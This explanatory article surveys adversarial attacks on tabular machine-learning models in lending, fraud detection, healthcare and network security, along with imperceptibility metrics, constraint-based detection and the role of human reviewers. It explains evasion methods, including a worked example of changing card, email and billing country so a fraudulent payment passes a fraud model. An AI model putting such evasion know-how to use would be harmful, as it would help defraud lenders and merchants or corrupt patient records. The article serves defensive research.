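# Detecting adversarial inputs in financial, patient and security data

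## What is an adversarial input, and how does one in a table differ from one in an image?

An adversarial input is a record that someone has deliberately altered to get the answer they want from a machine-learning model. Suppose a bank's model rejects an application for a loan of 10,000 euros over three years from someone who reports a monthly income of 2,950 euros. The applicant reapplies with an income of 3,050 euros and every other field unchanged, and the model accepts the application, although the applicant's ability to repay hasn't changed. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) describes a case of this kind and explains that it is hard because the new income must still fit the other financial figures, or the application will look wrong.

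Loan applications, card payments, lab results and summaries of network connections are all tabular data. They come in rows and columns, and each column (or feature) has its own meaning, type and range. A classifier is a model that sorts such rows into classes. Most classifiers compute a score $h(x)$ for the row $x$ and compare it with a threshold $t$. The decision boundary is the set of rows whose score equals $t$. The perturbation, usually written $\delta$, is the altered row minus the original. In the loan example, $\delta$ is +100 in the income column and zero everywhere else, which was enough to move the application across the boundary. An application further from the boundary would have needed a larger change.

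An attacker can alter an input to a trained model, which is called evasion, or alter the data the model learns from, which is called poisoning. A fraud ring poisons a bank's model, for example, when it gets its own payments into the training data labelled "legitimate". The distinction has become less clear with tabular foundation models, which are pretrained and predict a new row from labelled example rows supplied with it. An attacker can poison such a model by adding a bad row to those examples, without changing its training.

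How the attacker finds $\delta$ depends on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes three levels:

- A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and the training data. Few outsiders are in that position, and the point of studying it is to learn how a system fares in the worst case.
- A black-box attacker knows next to nothing about the model's insides.
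- A gray-box attacker is somewhere between. In finance, healthcare and security the important piece of partial knowledge is often the feature representation, meaning which columns reach the model and in what form.

Black-box attackers have two main methods. In a query attack, the attacker submits many versions of a record and observes the model's outputs. Itzhakev and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the attacker starts with a heavily altered record that already gets the desired output, then moves it back towards the original for as long as the output holds. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily send that many to an online malware scanner, but they would be rather conspicuous at a bank's loan desk. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, uses full access to that model to work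 out the alteration, and submits the altered record to the real target once. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers and counted 61 distinct attacks on tabular models, of which 32 were black-box, 23 white-box and 6 gray-box.

### The image case

Spam filters were an early target, in 2004, but most of the theory grew up around images after 2013. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the original formulation. Scale every pixel to lie between 0 and 1, pick the wrong label $l$ that the classifier $C$ should output, and solve

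$$\min_{x'} \|x - x'\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x') = l, \quad x' \in [0,1]^n.$$

The attacker looks for the image nearest to the original that gets the wrong label. Three measures of distance are in common use. $L_0$ counts how many values changed, $L_2$ is straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. They can give very different results for the same change. If every pixel of a photograph shifts by 1/255, the $L_0$ distance is as large as it can be, while the $L_\infty$ distance is so small that nobody would see the change. Carlini and Wagner considered these distances reasonable approximations of human perception, but said that none is perfect.

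The minimisation is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here $J$ is the model's error on the image $x$ with true label $y$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error, and the method moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the method changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time.

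Tiny changes to an image can be enough to fool a model because their effects add up across pixels. Take a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. Moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the shift in the score grows with the number of pixels. Later attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) take many smaller steps and pull the image back within the permitted distance after each one. After more than a decade of work on defences, *Position* (2025), a critical assessment of the field, still describes the problem of even these small, bounded changes as "largely unsolved to this day".

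### What changes in a table

Pixels are all the same kind of thing. Columns are not, and that already upsets the distances. *TabAttackBench* (2025) gives the example of income, which has a skewed distribution, next to employment type, which is a category. An intensive-care record puts a blood pressure beside an admission diagnosis, and a network record puts a byte count beside the name of a protocol. Before anyone can compute $L_2$ over such a row, the columns need a common scale, and the choice of scale is fairly arbitrary. Suppose incomes in the data run from 0 to 1,000,000 euros a month because of one very rich customer, and ages from 0 to 120. After rescaling to the interval from 0 to 1, one year of age counts for over eighty times as much as the 100 euros in the loan example. Itzhakev and colleagues conclude that $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ mean something only where all features are numeric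 and share a scale. $L_0$ survives better, since the number of edited fields says something about the attacker's effort. (What should replace distance is a question in itself, to which He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, answer with seven separate properties.)

Tables also tend to have few features, whereas a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has 150,528 input values. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) assembled five real datasets for testing attacks, whose sizes are given below. A feasibility constraint is a rule that every valid record satisfies.

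| Data | Records | Features | Feasibility constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 |
| Phishing web addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| Intensive-care patients | 91,713 | 186 | 31 |
| Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| Malware files | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |

With 28 features, the sum $\epsilon m n$ has few terms. An attacker cannot spread the change thinly over thousands of columns and has to change a few of them by amounts that a person could notice. The number of features is not the only factor, though. The malware data has by far the most features, but the neural networks trained on it in *TabularBench* lost at most two percentage points of accuracy under attack, even without a defence. Most of its features take part in each constraint, so an attacker can hardly change one feature without breaking a constraint.

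An attacker cannot change some fields, such as blood group and date of birth, which are examples from Dyrmishi and colleagues. The lender controls 19 features in the loan data, and 324 of the 756 features in the botnet data are fixed. Other features can change in only one direction. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who may be able to add calls to system functions to a program but not remove the ones it needs. Much of this depends on who the attacker is, since a clerk with write access can change the blood group in a hospital's database but a patient cannot.

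Then there are values that depend on each other. In the loan data the monthly instalment $I$ follows from the amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $R$ and the number of months $T$:

$$I = \frac{L R (1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}.$$

A loan of 10,000 euros at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14 euros. If someone lowers the amount to 9,000 euros without changing the instalment, the row describes a loan that cannot exist, because the instalment should be 298.93 euros. In a patient record, the body mass index has to match the height and weight. In a phishing detector's data, the hostname cannot be longer than the whole web address.

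Categories such as blood groups and network protocols can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that models usually receive categories either in one-hot form, with one column of zeros and ones per category, or as learned lists of numbers called embeddings. A gradient step treats one-hot columns like pixels and may well produce 0.5. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, show this with a field that records whether a web page uses a "mailto" link, where a value of 0.5 matches no possible page. Rounding makes the record valid again but may undo the deception. Switching to a different category can change what the correct answer is. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters one field, the same $L_0$ distance as a one-euro change in income, but as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, the applicant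 is now a worse risk, so the model is correct to reject them.

A model for tabular data may have no useful gradient. Random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, often do better than neural networks on this kind of data. A decision tree applies a series of tests such as "is the income above 3,000?", so its output jumps at each threshold and is flat everywhere else. The gradient is zero on the flat parts, so the fast gradient sign method doesn't work there. The model in the loan example could well be a tree, since a change of 100 euros at the right place flips the answer, while 500 euros elsewhere would do nothing. Attackers therefore search by querying the model or use gradients from a substitute neural network, as five of the seven attacks tested by Itzhakev and colleagues do against tree-based models.

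Some evidence suggests that tree-based models are harder to fool than neural networks, though they are far from safe. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) attacked both kinds of model with the same evolutionary search, which mutates records and keeps the most promising ones, in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*. The search produced valid, misclassified loan records in 97% of cases against a neural network and 42% against a random forest, and for botnet traffic in 100% and 5%. Tabular foundation models are neural networks, so unlike trees they have gradients that an attacker can use. The experiments in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) attack them with a version of PGD adapted to tables.

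Lastly, an attacker often cannot edit the row directly. A botnet operator sends packets, and the defender's software turns them into counts, averages and durations. Pierazzi and colleagues call the world of packets and programs the problem space, and the world of rows the feature space. The mapping from problem space to feature space usually has no inverse, so an attacker may know which row would pass but not what traffic would produce it. Altering traffic to produce that row also creates side-effect features, which are unwanted changes to the row. For instance, padding packets to raise their average size also raises the total byte count. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) treats this as a serious barrier and adds that researchers who publish attacks on network detectors often fail to check whether the altered traffic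 still works as an attack.

Attackers also have only indirect control over many inputs to financial and clinical models. A lender adds columns that the applicant never sees, and fraud models compute many of their columns from a card's past transactions. A clinical model may use the day's highest heart rate, so a false reading matters only if it replaces the highest true reading or exceeds it. Attacks are still possible. Pierazzi and colleagues automatically built working Android malware that evaded a well-known detector, typically within minutes per app.

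### Why a changed row can be an impossible record

An altered photograph is still a valid image as long as each pixel stays between 0 and 255, which, after rescaling, is the condition $x' \in [0,1]^n$ in the formula above. An altered table row must also satisfy every feasibility constraint, which adds a condition to the attacker's problem. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, had already required the altered record to stay within the set of valid ones, but in their experiments this meant only keeping each feature between its smallest and largest observed values. Those limits don't prevent the error in the loan instalment example, where every number can be in range and the row still be impossible.

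In 2021 experiments by Simonetto and colleagues, plain PGD, which ignores the rules, misled neural networks on 22% of loan records and 100% of botnet records, but none of the altered records was feasible. Repairing them afterwards with a mathematical solver did not help, because either the repaired record no longer fooled the model or the solver found no repair close enough. Including the rules in the search from the start did work. For a rule such as $a \le b$, the attack adds a penalty of $\max(0, a - b)$, which is zero when the rule holds and grows with the size of the violation. The evolutionary search that achieved success rates of 97% and 100% against the neural networks used penalties of this kind.

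Constraints stop attackers who copy a method from the image literature, but do much less against attackers who learn the constraints. Earlier researchers had reported attack success rates of at most 60% under automatically learned constraints and concluded that such constraints make models more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% under the same type of constraint with an attack better suited to tables. In *TabularBench*, where every successful attack had to obey the constraints, one undefended network's accuracy on loan data fell from 69.5% to 7.9%, and another's accuracy on intensive-care survival fell from 79.8% to 5.3%. Results varied widely by model and data, and some networks lost no accuracy on the botnet data.

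Each rule also gives the defender a ready-made test. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues imagine a monitoring system that quarantines any record that breaks a constraint and returns a rejection. The rules can come from people who know the data, or from software that mines them. Ben-Tov and colleagues mine denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that should never occur together, such as a web page where 100% of links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. Mined rules can be wrong, and Ben-Tov and colleagues judge them by whether invalid records break them and whether genuine records satisfy them.

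Those two qualities correspond closely to the pair of numbers by which researchers judge any detector of manipulated records:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{manipulated records flagged}}{\text{all manipulated records}}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{honest records flagged}}{\text{all honest records}}.$$

The detection rate is the share of manipulated records that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest records that it flags. Statisticians call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate. A detector that flags 450 of 500 manipulated records and 200 of 20,000 honest ones has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The false alarm rate is different from the share of alarms that are false, which here is 200 of 650, or about 31%. "Honest" means only that nobody altered the record to deceive the model. A purchase with a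 stolen card therefore counts as honest if the thief made no attempt to deceive the model, and the fraud model itself is meant to catch it.

Most detectors give each record a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial records but also flags more honest ones. NIST notes that users in security work need very few misses and very few false alarms at once. Checking applications against the instalment formula never flags an honest one whose figures the lender calculated correctly, and it catches anyone who changes only the loan amount. It does not catch an applicant who adds 100 euros to their monthly income, because no formula links income to the other values in the row.

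## What does "imperceptible" mean when there is no picture to look at?

Image researchers call an alteration imperceptible when people looking at the picture cannot see it. The word fits tables badly, because anyone comparing the original and altered rows can see that a loan applicant's monthly income has gone from 2,950 to 3,050 euros. A loan officer sees only the altered row and can judge only whether it looks wrong. No formula catches this change, but the officer might still find the application odd. "Imperceptible" can therefore mean that the change is small or that the altered record looks ordinary, and researchers have used it for both.

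Dyrmishi and colleagues separate three requirements for an altered record. It is feasible if it obeys the rules of its domain, it preserves the original's meaning if the correct answer stays the same, and it is plausible if an expert finds nothing strange in it. For photographs, keeping the change to each pixel tiny usually meets all three requirements, because the result is still a valid picture of the same thing. In a table, a small change guarantees none of them. For example, a loan applicant may raise their stated income by an amount that breaks no rule and hardly affects the risk of default, but an inspector may still question it because it doesn't fit the applicant's job or declared expenses.

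Researchers have no agreed way to measure imperceptibility in these kinds of data. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on poisoning attacks, lists the lack of a measure among its limitations and suggests that a good one would capture both how close each feature stays to its original value and how well the relationships between features are preserved. The second part is harder because the relationships differ between datasets and often only a specialist knows them. The most detailed attempt is probably the list of seven properties by He and colleagues.

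### Seven properties

Four of the seven are numbers, and for each, a lower value means a less noticeable change. Here $x$ is the original record and $x'$ is the altered one.

- Proximity is the length of the perturbation, $\|x' - x\|_p$. He and colleagues report it as $L_2$ and as $L_\infty$.
- Sparsity is the number of features that changed, $\sum_i \mathbf{1}[x'_i \neq x_i]$, which is the $L_0$ distance under another name.
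- Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{(x'-x)\,V^{-1}(x'-x)^T}$. Here $V$ is the covariance matrix of the data, which holds how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.
- Sensitivity is $\sum_i |x'_i - x_i| / \sigma_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of numeric feature $i$.

Sensitivity penalises changes to features that hardly vary. Suppose heart rates in a hospital's data have a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute and body temperatures have a standard deviation of 0.7 degrees. One extra beat adds 0.07 to the sensitivity, and one extra degree adds 1.43. A nurse would probably also consider the extra degree the larger change.

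The other three properties need knowledge of the subject. Immutability means that the alteration leaves alone the features that cannot or should not change, such as a date of birth. Feasibility, in the narrow sense He and colleagues give it, means that each value stays within a realistic range. Feature interdependency means that values which belong together still match, such as an age and an age group. (A feasibility constraint as defined earlier can cover either a range or a match between values.)

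### Two changes of the same length

The Mahalanobis distance is the least familiar of the four measures. Take two features with a correlation of 0.9, say monthly income and monthly card spending, and standardise them so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

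and a change of $a$ in income and $b$ in spending has the squared length

$$d^2 = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 1.8\,ab}{0.19}.$$

An attacker who raises both income and spending by 0.5 gets $d^2 = 0.05/0.19$, so $d$ is about 0.51. An attacker who raises income by 0.5 and lowers spending by 0.5 gets $d^2 = 0.95/0.19 = 5$, so $d$ is about 2.24. Both changes have an $L_2$ length of 0.71, alter two features and have a sensitivity of 1. Only the Mahalanobis distance $d$ differs. People who earn more usually spend more, so the first change follows the pattern in the data and the second breaks it.

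However, the formula measures only the change, not where the record started. A customer at (−0.25, 0.25), for example, earns slightly less than average and spends slightly more. The second change moves this customer to (0.25, −0.25). Both points are 1.12 from the centre of the data in Mahalanobis distance, so the altered record is just as ordinary as the original, even though the change was long. A reviewer who has only the altered record would have no reason to question it.

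The measure also captures only linear relationships. In the earlier loan example, someone lowered the amount from 10,000 to 9,000 euros and left the instalment at 332.14. Many genuine 9,000-euro loans with other interest rates or terms have an instalment near that figure, so the row may well get a low deviation even though no lender could have issued that loan. One-hot columns cause another problem because they always add up to 1 within a category, so $V$ has no inverse until someone drops a column or uses a substitute for the inverse.

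### How noticeable were the attacks?

He and colleagues tested five attacks on five public datasets: US census records for predicting income, German credit applications, records of criminal defendants (the COMPAS data), diabetes tests and breast cancer measurements. They attacked logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier and a small neural network, and left out tree-based models because the attacks need gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and PGD could move each scaled feature by up to 0.3. The other three, Carlini and Wagner's attack, DeepFool and LowProFool, search for the smallest change that changes the model's prediction. DeepFool treats the decision boundary as if it were flat, steps just across it and repeats. LowProFool is a similar method for numeric tables.

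Four of the attacks succeeded on 73% to 98% of records. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 45% to 91% of records against logistic regression and the neural network, but on at most 26% against the support vector classifier.

These rates probably understate the damage. He and colleagues count a success when the model's answer on the altered record differs from the true label. With two classes, an attack that flips every answer also corrects the model's mistakes, so its success rate equals the model's accuracy. Most of the attacks probably flipped almost every answer, because their success rates were close to the models' accuracy. For example, logistic regression was 85.3% accurate on the census data, and FGSM succeeded on 84.95% of records.

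He and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between success and imperceptibility. No attack had both the highest success rate and the least noticeable changes, and successful alterations tended to be larger than failed ones. Their results for the neural network show the trade-off on one dataset and hardly at all on another:

| Attack | Census: success | Census: $L_2$ | Diabetes: success | Diabetes: $L_2$ |
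|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.65% | 0.57 | 72.66% | 0.79 |
| PGD | 85.15% | 0.57 | 72.66% | 0.80 |
| DeepFool | 84.51% | 0.96 | 72.66% | 0.29 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 45.19% | 0.19 | 71.88% | 0.21 |
| LowProFool | – | – | 72.66% | 0.60 |

On the census data, Carlini and Wagner's attack made much smaller changes than FGSM and succeeded about half as often. On the diabetes data, it succeeded almost as often as FGSM while moving records about a quarter as far. The comparison of successful with failed alterations is also weaker than it looks. If the attacks flipped nearly every answer, many of the "failures" are records the model had already misclassified. Such records often lie close to the decision boundary, where a small change can flip the model's answer.

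The averages also hide what happened to individual records. One patient in the diabetes data looked like this before and after two of the attacks on logistic regression:

| | Original | Carlini and Wagner | LowProFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 74 | 136.88 | 199 |
| Insulin (mIU/L) | 45 | 43.81 | 2.65 |
| Body mass index | 29.7 | 45.97 | 67.1 |
| Age | 23 | 23.24 | 41.69 |
| Model's answer | no diabetes | diabetes | diabetes |

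Carlini and Wagner's attack had the best proximity, deviation and sensitivity of the five on this model and dataset. It still raised the body mass index by 16 points, or about 47 kilograms for someone 1.70 metres tall, which a doctor who had met the patient would notice.

He and colleagues call an index of 67.1 unrealistic. LowProFool pushed a second patient to exactly the same index and glucose value, presumably because it stops at the largest values in the data. If so, at least one real patient had an index of 67.1, so the value is rare but possible. The ranges He and colleagues used are mostly clinical reference ranges, and sick people often fall outside them.

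Other altered records were more obviously wrong. DeepFool changed an 80-year-old defendant's age to 18, the number of earlier offences from 0 to 38 and the race from "Caucasian" to "Native American", but left the age group at "Greater than 45". In another record it changed both the age and the age group, most likely by coincidence, since nothing in DeepFool links the two columns. When it attacked the neural network on the census data, it changed the race in 10% of records, the sex in 5% and the marital status in 17%.

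FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack never changed those columns, although they have no rule protecting immutable features. They changed almost every numeric feature and almost no categorical ones, and a likely reason is one-hot coding. Switching a category moves one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, an $L_2$ distance of 1.41, whereas a numeric feature scaled between 0 and 1 can move by at most 1. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* describes the same imbalance. An attack that minimises distance will therefore tend to change ten numbers slightly rather than switch one category, even though a reviewer might find the different category easier to accept.

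### A larger comparison

*TabAttackBench*, by some of the same researchers, extends the comparison to eleven datasets and four models, two of them transformers. It drops LowProFool, adds the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD, and uses random noise as a baseline. It also converts deviation into an outlier rate, the share of altered records whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold $t = \sqrt{\chi^2_{\alpha,d}}$. Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\alpha$ is the share of honest records that would exceed $t$ if the data followed a bell curve. With two features and $\alpha$ = 5%, $t$ is 2.45.

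On the census data, FGSM, PGD and BIM turned practically every record into an outlier. Carlini and Wagner's attack did so for 14% to 34% of records, depending on the model, and DeepFool for 20% to 46%. Results were similar on the defendants' data, with 100% for the first three attacks, 6% to 9% for Carlini and Wagner's and 22% to 51% for DeepFool. But on the breast cancer data, even Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool produced outliers in 67% to 93% of cases.

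*TabAttackBench* then combines the four measures into one imperceptibility score and plots it against the success rate. DeepFool has the best balance, with most of its results both effective and hard to notice. Carlini and Wagner's results are hard to notice but fall into two groups, one effective and one not. FGSM, PGD and BIM are effective but noticeable, and random noise is both ineffective and noticeable.

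The outlier rates support this ranking better than the combined score does. The score is a harmonic mean, so its smallest input dominates. Low values are good here, which means a single good value can hide the bad ones. *TabAttackBench* presents the harmonic mean as an advantage, on the grounds that a weakness in any one measure should show. For example, an attack could change every feature, turn every record into an outlier and have an $L_2$ distance of 0.9, but a sensitivity of only 0.01. After the benchmark's rescaling by $\ln(x+1)$, its harmonic mean would be about 0.04, well under the cut-off of 0.181 for "imperceptible". Such a low sensitivity is realistic, since no attack on the benchmark's particle physics data had a sensitivity above 0.03.

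The benchmark's settings also put FGSM and its relatives at a disadvantage. It fixed their budget at 0.3 on every dataset, which allows an age between 18 and 90 to change by almost 22 years, although its own search had found that 0.07 was enough on the physics data and 0.1 on several other combinations of data and model. On the census data, DeepFool had the largest $L_2$ distance of the four attacks in the earlier study (0.96 against the neural network), but between 0.30 and 0.41 in the benchmark. The ranking of attacks evidently depends heavily on how experimenters configure them.

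Some of the altered rows must also have been impossible. On the census data, PGD changed about half of the 99 one-hot columns. These columns encode eight categories, so switching all eight would change only 16 columns. Most rows therefore ended up with a category that had several values at once, or fractions of a value.

### Discounting the impossible records

If a test of a model counts such rows as successful attacks, the result says little about real attackers. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, present a tool called AURORA that gives them less weight. For each attack it computes a distance $D$ between the original and the altered records, adding the Euclidean distance over scaled numeric features to the number of one-hot columns that differ. It compares $D$ with a threshold

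$$T = 2C + \sum_j |\text{median}(X_j)|,$$

where $C$ is the number of categorical features and the sum runs over the numeric ones. The 2 is there because a valid switch of category changes two columns. If $D$ exceeds $T$, AURORA adds a penalty for invalid categories. It then multiplies the attack's success by a factor that depends on the excess $e = D - T$:

$$A = \begin{cases} 1 & e \le 0 \\ 1 - 0.9\,e/T & 0 < e \le T \\ T/(20e - 10T) & e > T \end{cases}$$

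An attack within the threshold keeps its full weight. At twice the threshold it keeps a tenth of that weight, and beyond that the weight shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

Silva and colleagues tried this on a tree-based model that classifies network connections with 99.7% accuracy from four features: the bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. HopSkipJump, a query attack from the image literature, changed the model's classification of 81.8% of 1,000 connections, but it put values as high as 247,739 in columns that may only hold 0 or 1. The distance was 147 and the threshold about 4, so the success rate was multiplied by roughly 0.0014, which reduced it to 0.12%. A version of HopSkipJump that rounds its results to valid values changed 42.9% of classifications, and the factor did not reduce that rate. A2PM, a method suited to tables,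 changed 89.2%, also with no reduction, and took 0.17 seconds, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes.

AURORA also gives the model a robustness score out of 100. With the methods suited to tables, the model scored 65 on average over the attacks and 13 when only the strongest attack for each goal counts. With the unmodified image methods, it scored 83 and 73. These higher scores are misleading because the image methods succeeded mostly by producing impossible records, and a tester who used only those methods would conclude that the model is safe. The 65 also overstates the model's robustness, because one of the attacks in that average failed on every record.

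The discount lets an attacker change both the protocol and the connection state without penalty, because the threshold with two categorical features is slightly above 4 and switching both categories gives a distance of exactly 4. AURORA does not check whether the new pair is possible. For example, a connection that ended with a TCP reset cannot have used UDP. Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between features to future work.

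### The objection that similarity is the wrong test

All of these measures assume that an attacker wants the altered record to resemble the original. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) dispute this in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. They argue that similarity is poorly defined in a table, since nobody can say whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is perceptible. They add that even with a perfect definition, a defender who studies only small changes would prepare for a fraudster who alters a payment from 200 to 201 dollars and ignore one who gets 2,000 dollars past the same model.

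They propose to ask what the alteration costs the attacker and what it brings in. The cost $c(x, x')$ can be in dollars, can differ between raising a value and lowering it, and adds up over the features. The gain $g(x')$ is what the attacker earns if the altered record passes. The utility is the difference,

$$u = g(x') - c(x, x'),$$

and the attacker goes ahead only if $u$ reaches some minimum profit $\tau$.

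In a conference talk, Kireev and colleagues illustrated this with a 267-dollar payment made with a Visa card, an epfl.ch email address and Italy as the billing country. The model flags it as fraud. The fraudster switches to a MasterCard (20 dollars), a gmail.com address (50 cents) and a British billing country (14 dollars), and the payment passes. Three of the four fields have changed, so the new row does badly on sparsity and proximity. That doesn't matter to the fraudster, who spends 34.50 dollars to collect 267, a profit of 232.50. On a 28-dollar payment, the same changes would lose 6.50 dollars. In another version of the example, changing the email address is enough, so even the 28-dollar payment is profitable.

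The framework also excludes attacks that nobody would have a reason to carry out. When DeepFool altered the 80-year-old defendant's data, the predicted risk rose from "Medium-Low" to "High", which few defendants would want. Similarity measures do not distinguish such a change from a useful one.

Kireev and colleagues tested the idea on about 600,000 card transactions, in which the attacker could change the type of card, the email domain and the device. Their attack is a greedy search that picks, at each step, the change that shifts the model's score most per dollar. On average over three models, it succeeded in 45% of cases with a budget of 10 dollars per payment, 57% with 30 dollars and 68% with no limit.

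Their experiments with defences give more direct support for including the attacker's gain. They tested adversarial training, which retrains a model on altered records, in one version against attackers with a fixed budget and in another against attackers who seek a profit. On home loan data, training against fixed-budget attackers did little to stop the profit seekers and, with some settings, raised their profit. Training against profit seekers helped against both kinds of attacker. However, the dollar amounts all depend on assumed prices, and for home loans the researchers count the whole loan as the attacker's gain. In response to doubts about prices, they argue that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs.

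### Where each view holds

The cost view predicts attackers' behaviour well when they buy what they need and no person looks at the result. A fraudster who gets a payment past an automatic check gains nothing from a small $L_2$ distance, and neither does a botnet operator whose traffic no analyst will read.

Measuring a change by what it costs the attacker is less useful when the attacker is a hospital clerk with write access, who can change any field in a patient's record for almost nothing. The clerk is limited by the risk that a doctor or an auditor will find the entry strange, so the plausibility of the record matters more than the cost of changing it.

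The seven properties are not equally useful for judging that risk. Proximity, sparsity and sensitivity compare the altered record with the original, which the reviewer usually doesn't have. They help researchers compare attacks, but they help a reviewer only when an earlier version exists, such as last month's lab results or a previous application. Immutability has the same limitation, because an auditor can notice a changed date of birth only if the old one is on file. Unrealistic values and mismatched features are visible in the altered record alone. So is an unusual combination of values, if the reviewer measures its distance from the centre of the data rather than from the original record.

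Kireev and colleagues leave room for this in their own formula, since they suggest subtracting the expected loss from detection from the gain. In the simplest case a reviewer stops the payment with probability $p$ and the fraudster then gets nothing, so that

$$u = (1-p)\,g - c.$$

For the 267-dollar payment with three altered fields, the fraudster breaks even when $p$ is about 87%. If the new email address alone is enough, the break-even point rises to 99.8%. Reviewers can hardly stop such cheap alterations by vigilance unless the bank also makes failure expensive, for instance by blocking the account. For the clerk, the calculation depends almost entirely on $p$. Neither He and colleagues nor *TabAttackBench* gives a value for $p$, because they computed their measures from the data and did not ask reviewers to judge the altered records.

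## Why might the people who review these records miss the change?

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to notice an altered record. He et al. think that people spot changed values in a table more easily than changed pixels. They show a photograph of a sleeping koala, which looks the same after an FGSM attack, and a patient's diabetes record, in which the same attack has obviously changed the numbers. Ballet et al. take almost the opposite view, arguing that most people can tell what a photograph shows and whether it looks altered, but that a table is harder to read and takes expert knowledge to judge.

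The two claims are about different situations. He and colleagues have in mind a reader who can compare two versions of the record number by number, whereas a loan officer or a nurse usually has only the altered one. Anyone who sees only the altered photograph can still recognize the koala and tell that the model's answer is wrong. The altered diabetes record, however, is a short list of numbers that may well belong to a real patient. Reviewers often can't check the model's answer either. Renard, Laugel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense* that a default would happen later, so nobody knows the correct answer when the application arrives.

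This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show how often an altered record would fool a reviewer. That depends on what reviewers see and how long they look at it.

### What reviewers see

Many altered records never reach a person. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, worked with an online retailer whose fraud model gives each purchase a score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves the 82.1% of purchases that score under 500 and rejects the 3.2% that score 617 or higher. Fraud analysts review the purchases in between, plus a few that the retailer's own rules select. An attacker who lowers a score from 550 to 490 has probably avoided human review, however odd the purchase looks. In that situation, Kireev and colleagues are right that imperceptibility can be irrelevant.

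An analyst reviewing a purchase sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the internet address, the type of browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst then approves the purchase, declines it or passes it to a senior colleague. In the experiment, three professional analysts judged 500 past purchases, about 15% of them fraudulent, under each of several conditions. With the purchase details alone, they took 79 seconds per case on average and caught 48.6% of the frauds. When they also saw the model's score, they took 51 seconds and caught 49.3%. These averages seem to include ten minutes added for every case that went to a senior colleague. If so, the analysts themselves spent about 40 seconds on a case.

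The researchers did not alter any purchases to deceive the model, and they used cases the model was uncertain about, so the results don't measure how often analysts miss adversarial inputs. But analysts who miss half of the ordinary frauds they review are unlikely to catch most of the disguised ones.

The model's score may make this worse. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier test with three analysts, in which half of the purchases were fraudulent. The analysts were most accurate without the score, and with it they were faster but less accurate. In the later test, the same analysts were both faster and more accurate with the score, mostly because they declined fewer legitimate purchases. The share of purchases they approved rose from 71.7% to 80.8%. With an adversarial input, the attacker has lowered the score, so an analyst who relies on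 it to save time may be more inclined to approve the purchase, though neither test examined this.

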